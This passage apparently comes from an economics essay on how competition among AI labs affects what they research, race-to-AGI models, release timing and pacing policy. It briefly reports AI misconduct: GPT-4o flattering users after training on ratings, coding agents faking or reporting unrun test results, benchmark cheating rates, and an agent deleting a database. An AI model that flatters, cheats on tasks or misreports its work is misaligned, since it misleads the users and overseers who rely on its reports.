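The table uses invented values, π = 0.5 and h = 0.3.

| Competition (c) | Effort of each level company | Effort of a follower | Share of time the companies are level | Advances per period, including copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 42% | 0.785 |
| 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 33% | 0.804 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 27% | 0.790 |

As competition increases, companies that are level with each other work harder to innovate, while companies that are behind work less. One of the level companies also pulls ahead sooner, so the industry spends more time with a discouraged follower. Eventually this outweighs the extra effort from level companies and total innovation falls, though with these numbers it changes very little.

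On this theory, more competition would make OpenAI and Anthropic do more research, while Meta and SpaceXAI might do less. It also predicts that competition will widen the gap between leaders and followers. Aghion and colleagues found this pattern in British industry. In AI, however, the top of the rankings became more crowded as usage spread across more labs.

The inverted U is open to doubt. When Aghion and colleagues used research spending instead of patents, they found the same shape in a much smaller sample, but it was not statistically significant. Their model also assumes that a leader does no research, because its follower would immediately learn its previous technology. Goettler and Gordon's model lets the leader extend its lead. In a version for nondurable products, the leader did more research as competition increased, and the inverted U disappeared. For durable products, followers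 did more research too.

*Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) found yet another pattern in the disk drive industry, a "plateau-shaped" relationship between competition and innovation. On the plateau, an extra rival makes little difference to research. The relationship also varied over time and with how productive a company was. The study covers 1996 to 2016, when the number of large manufacturers fell from a dozen to three, and estimates a model in which companies can merge, innovate, enter or leave.

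Igami (2019) points out in slides that a permissive merger policy may encourage start-ups to enter and invest, because they can hope to sell themselves later. In a seminar summary, Igami reported that the usual rule of thumb, which stops mergers when three or fewer companies exist, is about right. Igami and Uetake had put the threshold at five in a 2016 draft, so the number seems to depend on how one builds the model. If the pace of AI research similarly levels off once there are several frontier labs, losing one of them might barely change it, while a merger that left only one or two could matter a lot. Neither case would show whether the remaining labs had turned towards capability or products.

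### Why established companies move late

*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) compares established disk drive makers with new entrants from 1981 to 1998, a period that includes the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. An earlier version of the paper (Igami, 2013) reports that, across several such changes in drive size, only about half of the established makers ever adopted the new size. Those that did were about two years later than new entrants.

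Igami considered three possible influences on the timing. The new drives would take sales from an established maker's old ones (cannibalisation, or Arrow's replacement effect). Moving early could discourage rivals from entering (pre-emption). The change might also cost established makers more or less than it cost newcomers. Igami estimated a model from detailed industry records, then simulated what companies would do if they ignored each influence in turn.

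Established makers were held back by the risk of taking sales from their own products, even though they had a substantial cost advantage and strong reasons to pre-empt their rivals. This cannibalisation explained at least 57% of the gap between them and the entrants. Much of what looks like slow bureaucracy may therefore be a company protecting its existing profits.

Disk-drive makers faced many rivals and still delayed moving to new drive sizes, which weakens the argument that the leading AI labs have little to protect because rivals will soon overtake their models anyway. But AI labs appear less hesitant. Anthropic kept releasing new versions of Sonnet even though they took usage mostly from older versions. A drive maker had to build new assembly lines for each size, while a lab can often run its new model on the same chips as the old one. Google's search advertising may be a closer match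 to the disk-drive case, because AI answers could replace a separate and very profitable business.

The disk-drive study also doesn't show whether rivalry made the industry choose smaller drives over some other improvement. Everyone knew that smaller drives were coming, and Igami took this as given, so the study examines who moved to the next generation and when.

### What gets researched, and how carefully

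Of the studies considered here, only the Covid-19 drug study by Bryan and colleagues directly estimates how rivals change which projects firms choose. Work on protein structures comes close, because it measures which projects attract competition and how competition affects the way scientists do them.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 structures solved for the first time and recorded in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and similar molecules. They estimated each project's importance by predicting how often other scientists would cite the result, using facts known before the project began, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with projects at the 10th.

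For a less promising structure, the chance that another team was working on it at the same time was about 6%. For a promising one, it was about 3.8 percentage points higher. Scientists finished the promising structures about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years, but those structures scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on an index of objective quality measures, such as how fine a detail the data could reveal.

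Even if important proteins are harder to solve, that may not explain much of the quality gap, because adjusting for the size of the molecule reduced the estimated gap by only about 10%. The link between importance and low quality was weaker among publicly funded groups whose job was to map many kinds of protein, and who cared less about publishing first. In a survey experiment, scientists from several fields reported working faster and making fewer checks when they believed a project was very competitive.

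Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that papers from second-place teams received 21% fewer citations and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal. These teams still kept most of the credit, but the risk of losing some of it was evidently enough to make scientists hurry.

Researchers crowded into the most valuable problems, as theory predicts, but only mildly. Even the most promising structures were in a detectable race only a little over 10% of the time. Rivalry had a clearer effect on how carefully scientists worked. OpenAI may have made a similar choice with GPT-5, if market pressure led it to settle for a smaller final training run. If labs race to be first with a new capability and leave reliability for later, rivalry favours frontier capability over one kind of product improvement.

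Haste was also expensive because, although later work recovered most of the lost quality, improving a structure usually required an entirely new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. An AI lab can often update a model it has already released, so its rushed work may be cheaper to correct.

Cohen and Klepper also study the direction of research, but they relate it to firm size, since a firm with more output gains more from lowering its costs. They expect new products to bring more growth than cost savings do. For an AI lab, a more capable model is a new product and cheaper inference is a cost saving.

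A method that lowers computing costs can be worth far more to a larger company. Cutting the cost of serving customers by a tenth would have saved Anthropic about $270 million in 2025 and Z.ai about $0.9 million in the first half of that year. A much better model, by contrast, could have brought either company many new customers. Yet Z.ai and DeepSeek sell some of the cheapest models for a given task, so size alone cannot explain which labs work on lowering costs. A lab that is behind may need a low price to win any customers.

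The argument implies that if new labs divided the same customers among more companies, each lab would have less output over which to spread a saving, so its research would shift away from cutting costs. The commodity argument predicts the opposite. But the AI market is growing so fast that a lab can lose market share and still serve far more customers than a year earlier.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

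Intel and AMD licensed each other's technology extensively, while AI labs get little protection from patents and rely more on secrecy. This could affect what they research. Bryan and colleagues cite work by Petra Moser suggesting that inventors in countries with weak patents turned to things they could keep secret, such as Swiss watches. Similarly, an AI lab would prefer work it can hide, such as training methods and serving software, to features that rivals can see and copy. That could favour either frontier capability or lower costs, but it would discourage product breadth. Aghion and colleagues measure innovation by counting patents, which would miss much of the progress in AI because patents protect it poorly.

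**Imitation.** AMD did not match the average quality of Intel's chips until the middle of 2000, more than seven years into the period that Goettler and Gordon studied. Moonshot was selling a model with the same general score as Claude Fable 5.1 after 52 days. In Aghion and colleagues' formula, doubling h, the rate at which a follower catches up by copying, from 0.3 to 0.6 at full competition cuts the research effort of each level company from 0.74 to 0.57. But some imitation can increase research by keeping a follower close enough to compete. Goettler and Gordon simulated two equally strong companies and found that research was highest when a follower got about 40% as much help in catching up as they had estimated for the real industry. At that level, the two companies innovated 11% faster than a monopolist. If AI labs copy one another much more easily than chip makers did, rivalry may do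 less for original research than either study suggests.

**Outside funding.** The economic models assume that firms do less research when competition reduces the profit they expect from it. Labs funded by investors can keep spending after current profits disappear, as long as investors expect a large reward later. Intel spent 11% of its revenue on research during the period studied, and AMD spent 20%. Anthropic spent about 60% in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's total costs in 2025 were more than twice its revenue. Aghion and colleagues' measure of competition equals 1 when firms make no profit. OpenAI's 2025 loss would give a value of about 2.6, far outside the range the measure was meant to describe. If investors care most about who will have the best model in five years, they may also push labs further towards the frontier than customers would.

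AI models already write much of their developers' code, whereas a disk drive does little to help design the next one. Goettler and Gordon assume that a company innovates more easily when it is behind, because it can learn from the leader. Automated AI research could give the leader the advantage instead.

In their closest simulation, two equally strong companies cannot learn from each other. Being ahead was worth over $300 billion more than being behind, compared with $75 billion when the follower could learn, even though a lead brought similar short-run profits in both cases. The companies competed fiercely at first, but once one was seven steps behind, it gave up on research and the leader slowed down as well. If AI labs are in the early part of such a contest, their spending today is a poor guide to how hard the winner would work later.

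## What the direction of competition means for safety

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, even a potentially disastrous one, but that people could still influence which technologies came first. He used the term differential technological development for speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protections arrive first. For example, he thought defences against tiny self-replicating machines ought to exist before many groups can build the machines.

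*Differential Technology Development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors, made this idea more specific by proposing to delay technologies that increase risk and speed up three kinds that reduce it. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less dangerous. For AI models, a reliable way to detect deception would be one example. Defensive technologies limit the damage a dangerous technology can do without changing it, for example by finding and repairing software flaws before attackers can use them. Substitutes provide much of the same benefit with less danger.

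A lab that followed this advice would hold back frontier capability until protections caught up, and meanwhile get more out of its existing models. Making an existing model more reliable is a kind of substitute for building a stronger one, because it gives customers more without adding new dangerous abilities. But lower prices help criminals as much as hospitals, and a stronger model may be the best tool for finding software flaws. So moving from frontier work to product work only roughly means moving from dangerous technology to protective technology.

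### Why more labs can mean less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of winning but leaves less for safety, which makes a catastrophe more likely. In this model, when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

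A simplified version with invented payoffs gives the same pattern. Each of N firms puts a share a of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. The winner earns V = 100 if all goes well. With probability a, things go badly and every firm loses L = 100. The arrival of AGI is then worth this much to each firm on average:

(1 − a)V/N − aL

The table assumes a discount rate of 10% a year and a pool of resources that would produce AGI in two years on average if firms spent all of it on speed.

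| Firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of catastrophe | Value of AGI to each firm | Chance of catastrophe if every firm's resources double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.9% | 15.6 | 22.1% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 0 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 26.1% | −7.6 | 26.5% |
| 5 | 26.7% | −12.1 | 27.3% |

Once there are more than three firms, they race towards something they expect to make them worse off. If one of four firms dropped out, the other three would carry on, and it would still face roughly a 26% chance of losing 100, an expected loss of about 26. If it keeps racing, its expected loss is only 7.6. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda giving the same explanation: "Because other firms are racing."

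At the critical number, AGI is worth nothing to a firm on average, so the firm has no reason to hurry or delay it. It chooses the a that maximizes a[(1 − a)V − aL], which is a = V/(2(V + L)). Substituting this into the first formula and setting the result to zero gives N = 2 + V/L. A bigger prize raises the critical number, and a worse catastrophe lowers it.

The last column shows why extra resources have opposite effects on either side of that number. With two firms, AGI is worth having, and the firms spend on speed partly because they want it sooner. Doubling everybody's resources brings AGI closer anyway, so the firms can be more careful. With four firms, AGI is a bad prospect, and each firm holds back a little to postpone it. Once its rivals have twice the resources, one firm's restraint delays AGI less, so it spends more on speed. The changes are small in this example, but their direction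 suggests that limiting labs' computing power does not necessarily make them safer.

### How much depends on being first

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates what would happen if being first mattered less. The paper considers three labs that progress from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab keeps its own computing power, devotes 5% of it to safety and divides the rest between capability research and serving customers. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but moving faster also increases a danger that all the labs share.

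| How much arriving first matters | Computing power for capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in Gan's main case | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Not at all | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |

The last row is roughly the outcome one might hope for if labs competed only over products. However, Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The table therefore shows what follows from those assumptions and is not a forecast.

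The risk added by the contest also depends on how much of the danger each lab takes into account. Each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, since the other two bear the rest. Gan finds that removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the extra risk from racing, but removing it after making each lab count the full danger of its own research eliminates 39%.

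The labs in Gan's model respond to better safety research by speeding up capability research, which is a problem for differential technological development. If safety work produced knowledge 25% faster and labs kept their pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs raise the share of their computing power spent on capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Better safety research still helps, but the faster pace cancels about a quarter of its benefit.

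Theorists disagree about whether a greater danger would slow a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe appears in every competitor's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so its size deters nobody. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can pause while safety catches up, but if the risk is low, the game has no equilibrium in which evenly matched firms pace themselves permanently. The difference depends on whether a lab believes its own restraint would make disaster less likely, which it has little reason to believe if it thinks a rival will build the same system a month later.

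### Releasing too early, or waiting for somebody else

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms release AI products rather than how fast they do research. In their model, two firms each have a new AI product that may be unsafe, and each can release it now or test it for one period first.

Suppose each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe. In each period, a safe product earns 1 for a firm that has the market to itself, while an unsafe one costs the firm 1 before it withdraws the product. Immediate release then has an expected first-period return of 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1. If a period of testing would reveal any fault, the firms would earn most together by waiting. But a firm that releases a safe product first keeps a share k of the market after its rival arrives. With both periods counting equally, the expected gain from going first is

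(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − ½)

where λ is the chance that a product is unsafe and ρ measures how closely the two products' risks are related, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The table sets ρ to 0.5.

| First firm's later market share (k) | Gain from going first | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 | Both wait |
| 75% | 0.08 | Both wait or both release, depending on what each expects of the other |
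| 90% | 0.13 | Both release |

A firm that releases first alone loses 0.1, so a gain of 0.13 justifies it. The gain in the middle row is too small for that, but if the rival is releasing anyway, the two split the early loss and each loses only 0.05, which makes releasing worthwhile. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. Similar designs make a race more likely, because if one product is safe, the other probably is too, and the firms will have to share the later market. With identical risks, the gain in the middle row would rise to 0.11 and both firms would release. AI labs use much the same methods, so this effect is a reason for concern about them.

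Competition can also make firms too slow. Suppose two firms' designs share the same risk, the chance of a fault is 60%, private tests catch three-quarters of unsafe products, and the first firm to release keeps 60% of the market. Each firm's expected payoff is 0.10 if both release now and 0.07 if both wait. If only one releases, its expected payoff is 0.04, while the firm that waits can expect 0.16 because it learns from its rival's experience. So both wait, although they would earn more together by releasing early and withdrawing the product if it proved unsafe. But if an unsafe product would do enough harm to everybody else, society is better off when both wait.

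### Adding customers to the models

Neither model includes product work as a separate use of resources. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms choose only between speed and safety. Choi and colleagues let firms choose when to release a product but not how much to spend on improving it, and they leave safety investment for future research.

A third use would change the results in more than one way. If the four firms in the first table also had existing customers, each would have a business worth 25 if it lasted forever, but that business would end when AGI arrived. Firms would earn money while they waited, so they would put less into speed, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 26.1% to 22.5%, lower than for two firms without customers. If the business ended only in a catastrophe, firms would have more to lose from one, and the chance would still fall from 26.1%, to 23.4%.

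That calculation assumes that customers stay with a lab that falls behind. If they leave for whoever has the best model, competing for their business gives labs another reason to move fast. A lab would therefore be more patient if its customers had long contracts or used products that are hard to leave than if they switched models within weeks.

The effect on safety also depends on where a lab gets the computing power for more speed. A lab that divides its chips only between speed and safety must take every extra chip for speed from safety, but one that also serves customers could take chips from that use and leave safety unchanged. In Gan's model with four labs, each lab puts 95% of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety, leaving none for customers. Gan's formula ignores what customers pay, so these labs lose nothing by not serving them. Real labs need that revenue,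 which probably keeps some of their computing power out of the race.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) compares taking computing power for extra safety work from customers with taking it from capability research, counting what customers lose. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it delays better models and the point at which research chips become free to serve customers, whereas taking it from customers leaves the research on schedule. Capability research is still the source with the smaller overall loss if it uses more than about 64% of a lab's computing power, even if customers could use every chip that finishing the research would free. Gan notes that one frontier lab's accounts for 2026 show at least 73% of its computing spending going to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, a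 lab that wanted more safety work should take the chips mainly from capability research rather than from its products.

Product work would change the advantage of going first for the firms Choi and colleagues describe. The economists list switching costs among the reasons early firms keep a larger market share, so if labs compete by making products hard to leave, each has more to gain from an early release. Specialised products would have the opposite effect, because a firm serving different customers from its rivals would lose less by coming second.

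### Is competition over products safer?

The best argument that competition on broader products is safer is that the frontier would move more slowly. In Gan's model, the benefit comes from giving safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, so it depends on their using that time well. If they learned nothing, slower progress would increase the danger, because people would spend more months exposed to models that nobody had made safer.

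Customers also punish some kinds of bad behaviour. A company whose coding agent deletes a database, or reports results from tests it never ran, has a reason to try a competitor. If labs competed mainly on whether businesses could trust their agents, they would spend some of the money that now goes into larger training runs on making existing models do what people ask.

Wide use also reveals faults that laboratory tests miss. In Choi and colleagues' model, firms learn more from releasing both products than from releasing one, unless the products' risks are identical or testing already finds everything. But they assume that a firm can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe product. A lab can withdraw an AI model that runs on its own servers but not an open-weight one that thousands of people have downloaded, so learning from use is a much weaker argument for open releases.

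Competition toward broader products may not slow frontier progress, because product revenue pays for training runs, and some product work, such as making inference cheaper, directly makes models more capable. A lab with a very successful product might reach a dangerous level of capability sooner than a lab that put everything into research and ran out of money.

Customers can also reward undesirable behaviour. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had thought the model's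 behaviour slightly off before the release, but OpenAI relied on a trial with a small number of users, which had gone well.

The episode shows that public criticism can correct a product quickly, but this was an extreme case that people could recognise and laugh at. A model that was only slightly too agreeable might get better ratings for years without anybody complaining. When OpenAI later retired GPT-4o, users protested until the company restored it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws a comparison with recommendation algorithms, where healthy competition did not stop the spread of addictive content, since companies were giving people what they clicked on.

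Lower prices spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones. On the tasks that both models solved every time in the AI Security Institute's tests, $1,000 would pay for about 3,570 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro but only 80 of Opus 4.5. That helps a company looking for flaws in its own software, but it also helps an attacker, who needs only one success. Under differential technological development, defenders would get new abilities first. Open models trail closed ones in cybersecurity by six or seven months, which gives defenders some time to fix flaws, provided that the closed labs let them use their best models and keep attackers out. Anything that shortens the lag leaves defenders less time.

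Finally, customers have no influence over dangers that arise before a product exists. In Gan's account, part of the risk arises each time a lab trains a stronger model, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. A lab could sell dependable office software while a far more capable model caused trouble inside the company, and its customers would have no reason to complain until it was too late. Rivals cannot see such work either. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, firms would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stopped. If they cannot properly observe one another, the game becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the other will give up first. Competing on prices and features, which are easy to observe, does not reassure labs about what their rivals are training.

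Competition over products looks safer when it takes chips and researchers away from work on frontier models, but the case for it is weak when it mainly funds the next training run.

### Safety that customers pay for

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats limiting misuse and keeping AI systems reliable as separate national interests that commercial incentives will affect. The distinction is useful because customers have much more reason to pay for reliability than for preventing misuse.

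| Safety work | Who benefits most | Would customers pay for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping an agent from faking results | The customer | Yes, if they can tell the difference |
| Reducing flattery | The user, in the long run | Often not, because many users like it |
| Removing help with cyberattacks | Strangers | Rarely, and some would pay to keep the help |
| Checking an unreleased model for dangerous behaviour | Everybody | Only if the same checks improve the product |

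Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million, is worth $2 million to customers and prevents $50 million of expected damage to other people. A lab that can charge only its customers loses $8 million by adding it, and a rival that leaves it out can offer a lower price. That loss becomes harder to bear as labs compete more on price.

A firm that bears only part of the harm it causes does not always take too much risk, however, because it also keeps only part of the benefit it creates. Choi and colleagues work this out for a single firm. If its customers gain twice as much as it earns, the firm makes the right choice when it bears a third of the harm. It takes too much risk if it bears less than a third, and would be too cautious if it bore all of it.

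If the market rewards any kind of safety, it should reward agents that do not cheat on their tasks. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published results from 25 test scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper and faster line, in 62.8%.

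The three companies with the largest AI businesses made the three models with low rates of cheating, as one would expect if customers punished it. But Google also made the worst model on the list, with a rate nearly eight times that of Neon. Such a large difference within one company suggests that there is less pressure to make cheaper models honest, although smaller models may simply be harder to train well. Astra's honesty had also made no obvious difference to sales by the end of November, when OpenAI's annualised revenue was about the same as two months earlier. Customers had not yet seen these figures, and many cannot easily tell when an agent has cheated. Now that the rates are public, whether customers leave the worst models will show whether they lacked information or care more about price.

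Some safety work mostly protects people who aren't the lab's customers. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Few customers would pay extra for this change, and a security firm testing its own defences might pay less. Moonshot may have been thinking of regulators or its reputation, but it gave up some capability it could have sold.

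Kimi remained the best open model on the general index that Raschka used despite the sacrifice, so labs can provide at least some protection for third parties while giving up little. The sacrifice was also small relative to the model's progress. The previous model had scored 33% on the same test, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and released a model with the rest for anyone to download.

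## Policies that would change what labs compete on

In the contest formula, the effort labs put into frontier work depends on the frontier prize V, the product return m and the number of labs N. A government could try to change any of the three. With N fixed, only the ratio of V to m matters, so a policy shifts labs toward or away from frontier work only if it changes one proportionally more than the other. The table uses invented numbers.

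| Policy | V | m | N | Frontier effort per lab | Total frontier effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 2 | 25 | 50 |
| Limits on using new models for research | 80 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Government contracts that reward reliability | 100 | 1.25 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Government buys more AI of every kind | 125 | 1.25 | 2 | 25 | 50 |
| Help for a third lab to enter | 100 | 1 | 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 |

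A cap on computing power mainly affects the rate of innovation, but it can also change the direction. Suppose each of the two labs has 50 units of resources and a cap leaves it with 40. The formula still gives 25 units of frontier effort, so product work falls from 25 units to 15. In practice, scarcer products would earn more, so m would rise and frontier work would shrink too. But a cap alone does not steer labs towards products.

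### Making a lead less valuable

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Parekh explains that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, accept outside testing, and give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Capability thresholds would block stronger models unless safety and security had improved to match.

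The remaining proposal would restrict automated AI research. A lab would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Häggström (2026) quotes the proposal in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

Requiring labs to wait before using a new generation of models for research would reduce the part of V that comes from using one lead to build the next. In the earlier example, a lab needs 12 months to reach its second generation, each later generation takes half as long as the one before, and a rival follows three months behind. Under this requirement, both labs would continue their research with older models during the wait.

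| Waiting period | When the leader reaches its sixth generation | Rival's generation at that point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 months | Third |
| 14 days | 24.2 months | Third |
| 60 days | 27.0 months | Fourth |
| 90 days | 28.5 months | Fourth |

The longer waits delay the sixth generation by about four or five months and reduce the leader's advantage from three generations to two. They also shift labs from research toward serving customers. A lab could still sell its new model during the wait, so chips running that model would temporarily be more valuable for serving customers than for research. A ban on releases would have the opposite effect, since the lab would lose sales but could keep using the model to build its successor.

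Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version, with an exception for safety and security work. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) cited pressure from investors and the race with other labs as the reasons for 14 days rather than the recommended 60 to 90. Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks and, according to Parekh, is moving more than 100 technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. The rise is only weak evidence that investors thought the delay would cost Anthropic little, because they may have expected other labs to follow or the government to act.

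Häggström thinks waits of 14 days and 90 days are both far too short. If six more generations would take AI beyond human control, and no progress happened during each wait, 14-day waits would delay that by 84 days and 90-day waits by about a year and a half, though progress by older models would shorten the longer delay. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its rivals do.

Employees had asked for help with pacing before their leaders did. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. These tools matter because a lab has little reason to wait if it cannot tell whether its rivals are waiting. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, cited by Gan, finds that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. In its model,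 two evenly matched firms pause only if their technology is not too far ahead of safety; otherwise they race. An agreement may therefore be easier to reach early.

A waiting period would be hard to enforce even with good tools. Work on cheaper inference looks like product engineering, but it also lets a lab run more training attempts. A rival could buy access to the new model and use it for its own research. Inspectors would need to know what each model was being used for, which is much harder than counting chips.

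David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large labs can absorb fixed compliance costs but that the many small makers of custom business models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If compliance cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would take in that much in under seven hours at its third-quarter rate, while MiniMax would have needed more than seven months at its 2025 rate.

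Amodei would limit the rules to companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt most of the small models that Sacks had in mind. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that people can download and alter. Extending the rules to small models would make Sacks's objection much stronger.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry regulate itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first called for a slowdown. A leading lab might well welcome rules that kept every lab in its current position. But the waiting period is a poor way to do that, because it takes away some of the leader's growing advantage. Expensive audits would suit a self-interested leader better, because they would deter new labs.

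### Making product work pay better

Government purchasing could raise m if agencies paid for qualities that ordinary customers struggle to judge. For example, an agency might pay only for correctly finished tasks and fine a supplier whose agent faked its results. Agencies could also afford tests that a small business could not, and other customers could use the findings. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), names procurement among the tools for shaping the AI market.

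The effect of agencies' purchasing on what labs work on depends on the contract terms. If agencies bought the most capable model, they would raise V. Paying for reliability could also reward frontier work to some extent, because stronger models tend to be more reliable. A contract that set a modest capability requirement and then rewarded lower costs and fewer errors would give labs the clearest reason to do more product work.

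Public evaluations could do something similar for much less money. In Raman, Fang and Chen's model, labs invest more in the abilities that users weight more heavily. If buyers paid more attention to the strict consistency test in *Humanity's First Exam*, on which Claude Fable 5.2 came only ninth, Anthropic would have more to gain from fixing easy mistakes. But labs might train for the test and leave similar mistakes elsewhere.

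Interoperability rules would require companies to let customers move their data or connect competing services. These rules could push labs toward either broader products or more capable models, because they make customers less loyal to old products but quicker to adopt better ones.

The earlier calculation of when a lead pays gives a rough estimate of interoperability's net effect. A lab that spent $2 billion on a 52-day lead needed $110 million a week in extra profit to break even, if a quarter of that profit continued for a year after the lead ended. If interoperability let every customer adopt the new model immediately but meant that none of the extra profit outlasted the lead, the lab would need about $270 million a week. With those numbers V falls, but m may fall too, because a lab would earn less from product features meant mainly to keep customers from leaving.

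These rules can also discourage a company from offering a product at all. Apple decided not to bring its Siri AI to Europe because the EU's Digital Markets Act would have required it to give rival agents the same access to data, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #173*. Mowshowitz thought Apple had obvious security reasons to refuse. Letting a rival's agent read somebody's messages and make purchases is much riskier than giving it access to a music library.

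### Why a general subsidy can backfire

A government could also pay for research directly, but Bryan and colleagues warn that subsidizing every project in a field can worsen the direction of research, because the subsidy attracts more firms and so pushes all of them towards quick projects.

Their vaccine and drug example shows how this happens. Suppose it costs each firm 4 to enter. Two firms can each expect 5.47 from working on the vaccine. A third stays out, because with three firms each would expect less than 4. If the government pays 1 towards any project, the third firm enters, and all three race for the drug.

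| Subsidy | Firms | First project | Total value minus entry costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Vaccine | 2.9 |
| 1 for either project | 3 | Drug | −2.1 |
| 0.2 for the vaccine only | 3 | Vaccine | −0.4 |

The targeted subsidy keeps the firms working on the vaccine, though with these numbers the third firm still costs more than it adds. Patent buyouts, in which a government buys an invention so that others can use it freely, have the same weakness as general subsidies because they attract firms to the whole field.

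Bryan and colleagues also describe advice that expert mentors gave science start-ups during the pandemic. The mentors considered one company's vaccine technique far superior to its rivals' but told the company that the field was too crowded for it to succeed. They ultimately advised it to leave Covid-19 research or license the technique to a competitor that was further along.

Another of their remedies is an advance purchase commitment, in which the government promises to pay what the better invention was worth at the start, even if a partial substitute appears first. In the example, the vaccine would still earn 10, instead of 5, after somebody had invented the drug. This gives firms a reason to finish the vaccine, but they could still develop the drug first and collect the full 10 for the vaccine later. To prevent that, the government could pay only if the vaccine came first.

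The study estimated what would have led the efficient number of firms to work on Covid-19 vaccines. Paying inventors the full social value of either a vaccine or another treatment would have fallen slightly short. A commitment to pay 2.85 times a vaccine's private value, but only if it came first, would have been enough. So would a subsidy covering a little over a third of the cost of starting vaccine projects. These estimates hold the total number of firms fixed, so they leave out any new rivals that the money might attract.

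For AI, a buyer might commit to pay a set price for the first system that keeps hospital records with an error rate below an agreed level. Choosing what to ask for is difficult. Bryan and colleagues argue that people often know which inventions would be most valuable, but this is easier to accept for a vaccine in a pandemic than for AI. A general tax credit for AI research would not require choosing a target, but it would push labs towards whatever was quickest, which may be another round of scaling.

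The last remedy is joint research. Partners that share the reward have less reason to rush into an easier project to beat one another. Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline, normally rivals, formed a venture in April 2020 to develop a Covid-19 vaccine.

### More labs or fewer?

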